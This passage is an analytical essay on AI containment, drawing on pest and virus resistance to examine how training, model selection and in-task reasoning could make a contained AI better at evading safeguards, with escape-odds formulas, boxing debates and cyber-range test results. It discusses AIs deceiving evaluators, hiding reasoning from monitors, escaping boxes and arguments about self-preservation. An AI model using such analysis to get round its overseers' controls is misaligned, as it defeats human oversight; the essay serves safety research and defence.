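The apparent balance between a milder virus and more resistant rabbits did not last. Laboratory rabbits infected with Australian viruses from the 1990s suffered immune collapse rather than the usual form of the disease, and many died. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that some of these viruses killed laboratory rabbits faster than the original strain had.

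The researchers interpret the new disease as an adaptation to resistant wild rabbits. A strain of intermediate strength in ordinary rabbits is mild in resistant ones, which can soon control it, so strains that suppress the immune system more strongly now spread better. The earlier shift to milder strains fits this explanation, because in both periods selection favoured the strains that spread best among the rabbits of the time. The tests used laboratory rabbits, which lack the wild rabbits' resistance, so they do not show how many wild rabbits the newer viruses killed.

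Repeated releases of the lethal strain failed because they added virus without changing which strains spread best. The balance between virus and rabbits also depended on the rabbits not becoming more resistant, but the milder virus still killed enough of them to favour further resistance.

### What each practice needs, and how it fails

The crops, medicines and rabbits suggest several ways to prolong a defence, each of which depends on conditions that the defender has to check.

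| Practice | Conditions |
|---|---|
| High dose | Partial resistance isn't enough to survive, and every attacker gets the full dose |
| Refuge | Resistant attackers mate with susceptible ones or do worse in the refuge, and the defender can accept losses there |
| Acting early | Attackers are still few, and resistance is not already common |
| Combining measures | Each measure works by itself, no single change defeats several, and attackers rarely face one measure alone |
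| Stopping spread as well as harm | The defender can detect and block attackers that do no visible damage |

Refuges are the hardest of these to transfer to other contests. They work against insects largely because mating separates paired copies of a resistance gene. A microbe that reproduces by copying itself passes on its resistance intact, so a refuge can help against it only if resistance is a disadvantage in the refuge.

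Refuges also depend on farmers' cooperation. Jaffe (2009), in *Complacency on the Farm*, found that more than 90 per cent of American farmers who grew Bt maize complied with the refuge rules from 2003 to 2005, but only about 75 per cent did in 2008. The industry switched from telephone to internet surveys in 2007, which may account for part of the drop. However, compliance also fell in company visits to farms growing maize protected against corn borers, from 96 per cent in 2006 to 86 per cent in 2008. Because more farmers were planting Bt maize, the area out of compliance grew almost sixfold between 2005 and 2008, to 13.2 million acres.

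A farmer who plants less refuge gets the whole benefit, while the harm from resistance falls on everyone. Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) adds that many farmers use more rootworm-resistant seed than is profitable even for themselves, so better information might help. NC State University's *How social science helps keep bugs off corn* (2026) puts much of the blame on broad systemic problems that discourage growers from planting refuges. High compliance is possible, though. The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of the 2021 post‐market environmental monitoring report* reports 97.6 per cent compliance among surveyed farmers in Spain, a figure that includes some whose plots were too small to require a refuge.

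Seed companies can ensure that farmers plant ordinary seed by mixing some into every bag. But caterpillars move between plants, and one with a single copy of a resistance gene may survive if it feeds on both kinds, because it gets too little toxin. Mixing seed to solve the compliance problem can therefore undermine the high dose. EPA lists seed mixtures in the southern United States as a cause of faster resistance among insects that feed on the ears of maize.

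Something similar may have happened in Indian cotton. Farmers there grow hybrids, which produce some seeds that lack one or both toxin genes, and pink bollworm caterpillars feed on the seeds. *Segregation of Cry Genes in the Seeds Produced by F1 Bollgard® II* suggests that this lowers the dose and that resistance might have evolved quickly even if farmers had planted refuges. A full dose can also fail if resistance is dominant. *Dominant Inheritance of Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Corn in Busseola fusca* found that an African stem borer needs only one copy of the resistance gene to be resistant, so mating with insects from a refuge does not make its offspring susceptible.

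**Cross-resistance and late combinations.** The western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots, evolved resistance to one Bt toxin, which also made it resistant to two closely related toxins. Researchers detected resistance to one of these in the field before farmers had planted any crop that produced it. The beetle also evolved resistance to a fourth, less similar toxin. According to *Sequential evolution of resistance by western corn rootworm*, maize that combined the first and fourth toxins then suffered substantial damage.

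Seed companies next added RNA interference, which kills the beetle by switching off one of its essential genes and has no strong cross-resistance with the toxins. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* analysed 998 measurements from 12 field studies and found that the combination of RNA interference and toxins protected roots less well where the beetles already resisted the toxins. RNA interference still worked in those fields, but the toxins added little protection. Australia avoided this problem in its cotton by introducing each new toxin while the older ones were still effective.

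## Deciding whether a contained AI adapts to its containment

A contained AI can take part in an arms race only if its success or failure against the containment affects what it, or the version that replaces it, does next. Crop pests meet this condition because an insect that dies on a Bt plant leaves no young. An AI that runs into a safeguard may behave as it did before, and so may its successors.

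The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, makes the condition exact. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for any measurable trait. Let the trait be the ability to get past a particular safeguard, and let $q$ be the share of variants that have it. If variants with the ability leave $f_1$ copies on average, variants without it leave $f_0$, and every copy inherits the trait, one round of selection changes $q$ by

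$$\Delta q = q(1-q)\,\frac{f_1-f_0}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average number of copies over all variants. If the ability makes no difference to the number of copies, $f_1 = f_0$ and nothing changes, however often the safeguard fails. Training has a similar effect, although it makes no copies.

### The three adaptation channels

| Channel | What carries over | How fast it works | Who controls it |
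|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes to the model's weights, which affect every later use | Over many scored attempts | The developer, who chooses the tasks and the scoring |
| Selection among models | Whichever models, instructions or settings someone keeps and copies | One step each time a new version replaces an old one | The developer, and anyone else who can choose or modify versions |
| Reasoning during a task | What the AI has worked out, until the task ends or for as long as it keeps notes | Minutes or less | The AI, within the developer's limits on time, memory and tools |

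A safeguard affects training whenever it affects the score. If the safeguard blocks some of the tasks the developer rewards, an attempt that happens to get around it scores higher, and training makes getting around it more likely.

Training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs at least once. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of getting past the safeguard, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in 1,000, that is about 1 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 1,000 and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. A safeguard that seems sound in a short trial can therefore fail often enough during a long training run for the model to learn from it. The developer can prevent the model from learning this way by excluding from training both the safeguard and any records of runs in which the model met it.

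A group of model variants can adapt through selection even if no single model learns anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of a language model the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

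In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so a copy had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market accuracy had no effect on a copy's balance, but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. A copy that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average output fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy also fell, from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", and a model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working.

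No copy knew the payment rules, remembered earlier rounds or learned whether its answers were right. When the researchers removed copies at random instead, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. The rewriting itself therefore did not cause the fall in accuracy. The experiment used one model and had no safeguard to beat, but a similar side effect could weaken containment. A developer who keeps choosing the models that are cheapest to run may end up with ones that write out less of their reasoning, leaving a monitor less to read.

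Safety tests are also a form of selection. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated models as bundles of "beliefs", each with one score for how good it looks in a test and another for how much good it does. Deceptive beliefs look good but do harm. If both scores follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

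$$\frac{1}{4}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

The figure is 25 per cent if the test is uninformative and still about 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8. Models that tested well then contributed more to the next generation.

In one version of the simulation, 10 per cent of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, but 32 per cent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The true starting share was above 10 per cent, because some beliefs from the neutral group also look good and do harm, so the rise was smaller than it appears. Eicher found that deception fell significantly, without a loss of test performance, only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed and new beliefs kept appearing. The beliefs are numbers in a simulation, so the percentages do not carry over to real models, but the mechanism requires only a test that some harmful variants can pass.

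The developer loses some control over this channel when AIs help to design their successors. In Harris's model, AIs propose the designs and people decide how much computing power each one gets. If a design can get more computing power by misleading human evaluators, selection favours deception as well as real ability. Suppose one design has an ability of 10 and doesn't deceive, while another has an ability of 9 and gains 2 from deception. The second gets 11 units of computing power for every 10 that the first gets, and eventually replaces it despite being less able.

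Harris suggests allocating resources by objective results instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling an evaluator, but not necessarily the reward for beating a safeguard. If the safeguard hinders the task, a design that gets around it will achieve better results.

An AI can adapt within minutes during a task by trying one approach, seeing it fail and trying another. This requires no change to its weights and no population of rivals. What it has worked out normally disappears when the task ends, unless it can store notes. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points to an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run, and whose revisions can be combined with updates to the model itself. In such a system, something the AI works out in one task can become permanent.

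Rana and Singh propose checking a whole system, and not just its model, for five properties:

- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging models.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as a benchmark, sales or the ability to evade controls.
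- It has access to outside resources, such as a browser or cloud computing.

They also want developers to keep lineage records, which would help trace where an ability came from. The list suits the danger they have in mind, an AI that becomes a self-sustaining lineage. A contained AI can adapt with fewer of these properties, because its developer may do the copying for it.

### Testing for an open channel

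To test the training channel, the developer trains two copies of a model from the same starting point on the same tasks. One copy trains with the safeguard present, and the other, the control line, trains without it. The developer then tests both copies against the safeguard in a setting where a breach does no harm.

If the copy trained with the safeguard beats it more often than the copy trained without it, the model has adapted to the safeguard. If both copies have improved equally, the improvement came from general ability, and keeping the safeguard out of training would not have prevented it. A test at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs about 770 encounters for each copy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer needs several copies of each kind.

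To test whether selection among models is producing adaptation, the developer can compare the models it kept with those it discarded. If the kept models are consistently better at getting past the safeguard, the developer's choices favour that ability, whatever reasons it gives for them. To test whether a model adapts through reasoning, the developer can give it two series of attempts, one with its memory intact and one with its memory wiped after each attempt. If the success rate climbs only when the memory is intact, the AI is learning from its failures.

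### Breeding or natural selection

Researchers disagree about how strongly any of these channels will favour AIs that evade control. The dispute began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Earlier accounts of AI risk had mostly imagined a single powerful system with a badly chosen goal, but Hendrycks considered many competing agents and compared dangerous ones to an invasive species. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in survival and reproduction, and Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between militaries will supply all three. Altruism evolves only under special conditions, for example between relatives or between partners who can return a favour. Kinship and reciprocity would give far more capable AIs little reason to help people, so selfish AIs should do best.

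The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that these three conditions are only a minimum, and that processes meeting them can be more or less Darwinian. Typical natural selection works through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers copy ideas from one another, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI with domestic animals, whose breeders can select for docility. In their view, even a ruthless market need not favour selfishness if customers want obedient products. They accept that AIs could pose a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

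In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that any imperfect measure against an evolving organism undermines itself, because it selects most strongly for ways around the measure. They cite antibiotic resistance, and expect attempts to control an evolving AI to undermine themselves in the same way unless the control is completely effective. Boudry quotes this argument at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

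The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes why researchers do not regard breeding AIs as safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits that had no bearing on whether people could control them, but developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which may make an AI better at deceiving people and escaping. The AI would not have to be cleverer than people to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

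Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He adds that when many people modify openly available models, much as independent breeders produced different kinds of dog, their varied aims make it less likely that all AIs become selfish. Developers also retrain models that deceive, so he argues that deception lowers a model's chances of surviving to the next release.

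*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and that limited testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. It adds that some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, which could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that breeders also judged dogs for thousands of years without understanding their genes. That is true, but a breeder who misjudges a dog loses little and can see the mistake when the dog bites.

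For a contained AI, this dispute depends on whether evasion improves whatever the humans measure, which is a narrower question than whether AI is bred or wild. If it does, human selection can favour evasion. Chess programs never won more games by getting around their developers' controls, so $f_1-f_0$ was zero for them. They are good evidence that ability alone does not create pressure to evade control, but they don't show what happens when the controls interfere with the task.

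Boudry's point about retraining is right for evasion that developers notice. Suppose ten of 100 variants evade a safeguard, and evading it brings them 10 per cent more copies each round. Nine of the ten are clumsy, and the developer catches and removes half of those each round. The tenth is never caught. After ten rounds, evaders have fallen from 10 per cent of the population to about 3 per cent, and the programme looks like a success. After 48 rounds the clumsy ones have vanished, but descendants of the undetected variant make up 52 per cent of the population, so the developer has selected for evasion that it cannot detect.

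However, Müller and colleagues overstate the pressure. If a developer discards most models for being slow and hardly any because a safeguard stopped them, selection will favor speed far more than evasion. Imperfect control also does not always lead to resistance, since many pests have stayed susceptible to Bt crops.

If some AIs went feral, Boudry would expect a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently. Biology only partly supports this. Many natural enemies coexist for a very long time, but some garter snakes seem to have escaped their arms race with poisonous newts, and viruses in small, closed cultures often died out. An AI with few copies might be in a similar position.

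### Programs that evolve against one another

Experiments with software can show which of these patterns appear without genes or bodies. In Tierra, an early simulation, programs copied themselves in a shared memory and competed for processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, and then other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, though nobody had set this as a goal.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs share a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. The model rewrote the programs, and the researchers kept the versions that survived longest and eliminated the most rivals. They also kept weaker programs that behaved in different ways, because these sometimes led to better ones.

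Researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written fighter programs. Of the human-written programs, 96 per cent lost to or drew with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or drew with only 28 per cent of them. Each had specialised against the opponent it trained on.

The researchers then ran the process in rounds, with each new program having to beat the unchanged winners of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, later programs did better against 317 human-written fighters they had not faced before. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as different as before.

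Kumar and colleagues found that programs adapted only to the latest opponent often formed cycles, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. When each new program faced up to ten earlier winners instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77 per cent. A developer who tunes each safeguard only against the newest model risks similar cycles, and keeping older models to test against would help to avoid them.

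An AI that trains against a succession of different safeguards may also acquire a general ability to beat safeguards, including ones it has never faced. Leaving a safeguard unchanged does not prevent this. In Core War, the new programs learned to beat their opponents even though those opponents were frozen.

The programs changed less and less in later rounds, partly because of the design. With ten earlier winners in the arena, one new opponent makes up only a tenth of the competition, so each round requires a smaller change. The slowdown therefore may not mean that the programs were approaching an equilibrium, and two sides that adapt at the same time might not slow down like this.

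Contests between programs can also stall because one side gets too far ahead, which researchers call disengagement. Suppose a developer evolves attacking programs and tests each one ten times against a safeguard. If an ordinary attacker wins half the time and a better one wins three quarters of the time, their scores will usually differ. If the ordinary attacker wins one time in 1,000 and the better one wins three, the better one has a 97% chance of scoring zero, like nearly all the others. Selection then has no difference in scores to act on. With 10,000 tests each, they would score about 10 and 30, and selection could resume. A strong safeguard therefore holds back an attacker's improvement only while attempts are few.

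*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) shows the opposite kind of mismatch. Four defenders guard one end of a grid while an attacker designs units and sends them down the grid's ten lanes. Both sides learned over 500 games, and Hill averaged the results of 100 independent runs. For comparison, Hill also trained each side against an opponent that acted at random.

| Tactic | Use after training against a learner | Use after training against a random opponent |
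|---|---|---|
| Attacker shields one unit with another | 98% of games | 21% |
| Attacker strikes on both flanks | 94% | 14% |
| Defenders spread out to cover several lanes | 93% | 13% |
| Defenders concentrate on one threat | 81% | 9% |

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. The comparison does not quite establish this, because a random opponent is weak as well as unchanging. Attackers who faced random defenders won in 14 steps on average, so they neither needed clever tactics nor had time for them. Testing against a skilled opponent that had stopped learning would separate the effect of mutual adaptation from the effect of the opponent's skill, and the results from Core War suggest that such an opponent can still drive improvement. Hill's result suggests that an AI is unlikely to develop elaborate ways around a safeguard it can beat with simple ones, so simple attacks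 do not show that the AI is incapable of more elaborate ones.

### Where the biological analogy breaks down

Some agents can plan, unlike natural selection. A virus that needs two mutations at once must wait for both to occur by chance, while an agent that sees it needs two changes can make both on its first attempt. Harris notes that an AI may also design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, whereas biological offspring differ only slightly from their parents. Boudry and Friederich treat foresight as a reason to expect less selfishness, because they mean the foresight of human designers. An attacker's own foresight removes one of the main things that slow it down.

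Some of the calculations that work for microbes don't work for an agent that can plan. If the agent doesn't search at random, an unsuccessful test of random variants is little evidence about what it can do. A long quiet period is also weaker evidence that it has found no weakness, because it may know of one and have no use for it yet. And an AI that keeps notes on every safeguard it has met won't necessarily get worse at evading old safeguards as it adapts to new ones. If it doesn't get worse, escalation is more likely than fluctuating selection.

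The developer has powers over the AI that rabbits don't have over foxes. It decides how often the AI encounters the safeguard, how many variants exist and when a new generation appears. It can also restore an earlier model or stop training. In principle, it can completely prevent the AI from adapting through training or selection, which is why Müller and colleagues recommend that human control over the reproduction of AI be centralized and absolute.

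But the developer also wants the attacker to become more capable. A more capable AI is more useful and may be harder to contain, so Müller and colleagues see a trade-off between usefulness and control. Foxes get faster partly because rabbits do, but AI models have been improving quickly for commercial and scientific reasons unrelated to any safeguard, so a safeguard can fall behind even if every adaptation channel is closed. And once the developer has published a model's weights, it can't restore an older version or stop others from selecting for evasion.

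Most of the biological results describe averages over populations that survive many losses. If a single breach would be irreversible, the relevant number is the chance of no breach, which is $(1-p)^n$ over $n$ encounters, where $p$ is the chance of a breach in each one. With $p$ at one in 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a breach is 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, the defender has to reduce $p$ to about one in 100,000.

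A final loss also ends the defender's side of the arms race, because there is no next round in which to respond. Similarly, in Harris's model, selecting for fitness that correlates with usefulness produces about as much usefulness as one would predict if the harm an AI can do is limited, but if the harm is unlimited, catastrophe remains possible even at maximum fitness.

How much weight to give such an outcome depends partly on values. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this principle ignores the benefits people forgo, and blames it for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided. Boudry allows that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception, but doubts that a rogue AI could improve fast enough to win permanently before anyone responded.

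Finally, the agent may not want to get out. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in its own spread and does nothing unless asked. Deceiving a particular user does not affect the model's future, whereas a moth whose wings deceive birds leaves more offspring. Others expect almost any goal to give an AI a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. Boudry finds that argument weak and speculative.

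Training and selection among models can adapt an AI to its containment whether or not it wants to survive. The copies in the simulated market did not know they could go bankrupt, yet their prompts still adapted to the market. Motives do matter when an AI reasons during a task, but motives other than a wish to survive could also lead to a breach. An AI told to finish a job has a reason to look for a way around whatever blocks the job.

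If an AI has no reason to escape, its attack success rate will be low even behind a weak safeguard. The safeguard is then untested, and the rate could jump when a new task or user gives the AI a reason. To find out what the AI could do, the developer can instruct it to escape a simulated environment, where a breach does no harm, reward it for succeeding, and measure how often it does.

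## Judging proposals to isolate an AI

A developer can limit what an AI is able to do even without being sure what it will try to do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a strict version of this idea, an "Oracle AI" that is more intelligent than people and acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper finds that even this narrow arrangement poses considerable challenges.

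Many of the AIs that developers now isolate do more than answer questions. A developer might run a programming agent on an isolated computer, let it reach only a short list of internet addresses, give it no passwords that work elsewhere and wipe the computer after each task. Safety testers need similar arrangements because they ask models to do dangerous things. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests. In October 2026, it described changes it had made to secure its test environment and the work that remained.

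The main argument for boxing an AI is that it doesn't require knowing the AI's goals, which nobody can reliably read from its weights. Boxing relies instead on things an engineer can check, such as whether a cable is connected. A missing channel is also equally effective against an AI that is trying to get out and one that is only following a careless instruction.

One objection is that a useful AI has to affect something. If people act on an oracle's answers, the answers are a channel to the outside world. Another objection is that a developer's box contains only the copies inside it, not similar models that other people run. According to AISI, models whose weights anyone can download lagged the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and newer measurements show a smaller gap.

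Security researchers also distrust defenses that rely on keeping intruders out. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) describe how companies in the 1990s put firewalls between their networks and the internet, but intruders who got through often found little protection on the other side. They argue that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable, so defenders should build systems that can absorb an attack and recover.

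Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about irreversible harm. They argue that detection comes too late, so the only remaining defence is to remove the ability to cause such harm. The two positions are compatible because they concern different losses, and boxing matters most for the irreversible ones. A company can restore a damaged database from a backup, but a developer may be unable to retrieve a copy of an AI that has escaped.

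### What a final loss does to the odds

A fox that misses a rabbit can hunt again tomorrow. A boxed AI that its developer catches trying to get out may never have another chance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and the developer catches it with probability $c$. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the AI can try again. If being caught ends the contest, the AI's chance of eventually getting out is

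$$s + (1-s-c)\,s + (1-s-c)^2 s + \dots = \frac{s}{s+c}$$

With $s = 0.01$ and $c = 0.20$ this is about 5 per cent, and the contest lasts about five attempts on average. If being caught had no consequences, the AI would have a 63 per cent chance of getting out within 100 attempts and would be certain to do so eventually.

| Success per attempt, $s$ | Caught per attempt, $c$ | AI gets out if being caught ends the contest | AI gets out within 100 attempts if it doesn't |
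|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% | 99% |

When $s$ rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the AI's chance of escaping rises from 5 to 20 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, the developer would have to catch every attempt that fails, as in the last row. Lowering it further would take a better box that makes each attempt less likely to succeed, because catching attempts only limits how many the AI gets, and the first alone succeeds 5 per cent of the time.

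The calculation assumes that the developer ends the contest for good. If the developer repairs the hole and restarts the same model, a new contest begins. Over ten contests, a 5 per cent chance of escape grows to 39 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance grows to 89 per cent. If twenty copies each have a 5 per cent chance in separate contests, the chance that at least one escapes is 62 per cent. But if catching one copy stops them all, the chance stays at 5 per cent, however many copies take turns.

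The formula also assumes that $s$ stays the same, but an AI that can plan might wait until it is more capable. If it expects $s$ to reach 0.05 and $c$ to stay at 0.20, waiting makes it about four times as likely to escape. A severe response to failed attempts may therefore reduce the number of attempts now without reducing the danger later.

The pressure on an AI to try to escape its box depends on whether the box hinders the work that the developer rewards. An AI that writes mathematical proofs doesn't need a network connection, but a programming agent that has to install software may run into the limits of its box in every task.

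### How fast the attacker is improving

An AI can get better at escaping a box even if the box puts no pressure on it to improve. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at attacking computer networks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

The best public estimate of the speed of that general progress covers one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

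Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. It also guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

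Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Performance on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor predictor of performance on messier work. METR did not measure the ability to escape containment.

Even so, doubling the attacker's pace would matter a great deal to a defender that relies on updates. Veller and colleagues analysed a contest in which each side can always answer the other. In that contest, the share of time the defender spends behind depends on how long each side takes to respond. If both take 60 days, the defender is behind half the time. If the attacker takes only 30, the defender is behind two thirds of the time, unless AI speeds up the defender's work as well.

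A defender's delay includes the time it takes to notice a change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July 2026 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer that plans to tighten isolation once its models cross a threshold may therefore start late.

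Tests of hacking skill measure something closer to what a boxed AI would need. AISI builds simulated company networks, which it calls ranges, and checks whether a model can take one over without help. The model starts inside the network, as a boxed AI would. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

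AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberate way in, whose design had passed a security review. Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to build. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

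| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced these results on 1 December. They form one row of a time-shift table, with a fixed defender facing successive attackers. The attackers clearly improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, never succeeded, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is consistent with any true success rate above about 78 per cent.

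Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test favoured the attackers: the model's own cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A box can also be much smaller than a company network, with fewer machines and accounts to attack. The result is therefore strong evidence against using an ordinary, well-run corporate network as a box, but weaker evidence against using a bare computer with one narrow outlet.

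Some targets have withstood capable models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17 per cent with Sol to 39 per cent with Astra, and on the "Easy" ones from 14 to 63 per cent. OpenAI, which makes both models, said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

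AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and models released since then have exceeded the faster trend.

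Task length does not measure the chance of escaping a box, but suppose, for illustration, that $s$ doubled as often as task length did. Then $s$ would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 in about 19 months at the older rate and 11 months at the newer one. At the newer rate, a box that gave the AI a 5 per cent chance of escape when the developer approved it would give it a 20 per cent chance within a year.

A developer can also slow the attacker down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of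 two to three days.

The two figures differ because they apply to different defenders. Anthropic's engineers get six more weeks to prepare for Anthropic's next model. Someone defending against AI in general gets only a few days, because other developers carry on and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research. A single pause also gives the defender only one head start, so a delay has to recur to change how often the defender is behind in the long run. Anthropic is also trying a recurring delay, in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If this lengthened a 60-day cycle by the full 14 days, a defender that also needs 60 days to catch up would be behind 45 per cent of the time instead of 50.

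### What isolation takes away

For a box, the cost of resistance is the usefulness that the AI loses. A developer that weighs this against the risk should keep the box if

$$(P_0 - P_1)\,L > kU$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the yearly chances of a breach without and with the box, $L$ is the harm from a breach, $U$ is the yearly value of the unboxed AI, and $k$ is the share of that value that the box removes. Suppose a box lowers the chance from 20 to 5 per cent and removes 30 per cent of the value. It is worth having if a breach would do more than twice as much harm as the AI does good in a year. If the chance is only 1 per cent to begin with and the box lowers it to 0.25 per cent, the harm has to be 40 times the yearly value.

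A developer that has never had a breach may well assume that $P_0$ is small, and loosen the box. It may also ignore part of $L$. If nine tenths of the harm would fall on other people, a developer that counts only its own losses will consider the box worthwhile only when a breach would be 20 times as harmful as the yearly value, instead of twice. Nagaraj and Lee similarly derive that when institutions' failures spread to one another, each institution spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the number of others it could harm. Farmers who planted too few refuges had a similar incentive.

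Isolation also sacrifices more usefulness as the AI becomes more capable. A chatbot that drafts letters loses little without a network connection, while an agent that could run a software project unaided may lose most of its value. In the animals and bacteria discussed earlier, a defence usually slows the defender's growth by an amount that doesn't depend on the attacker's abilities. A developer who boxes an AI, however, gives up the use of the same abilities that make it dangerous, so the temptation to open the box grows with the danger. Developers will probably remove many boxes before any AI has escaped them.

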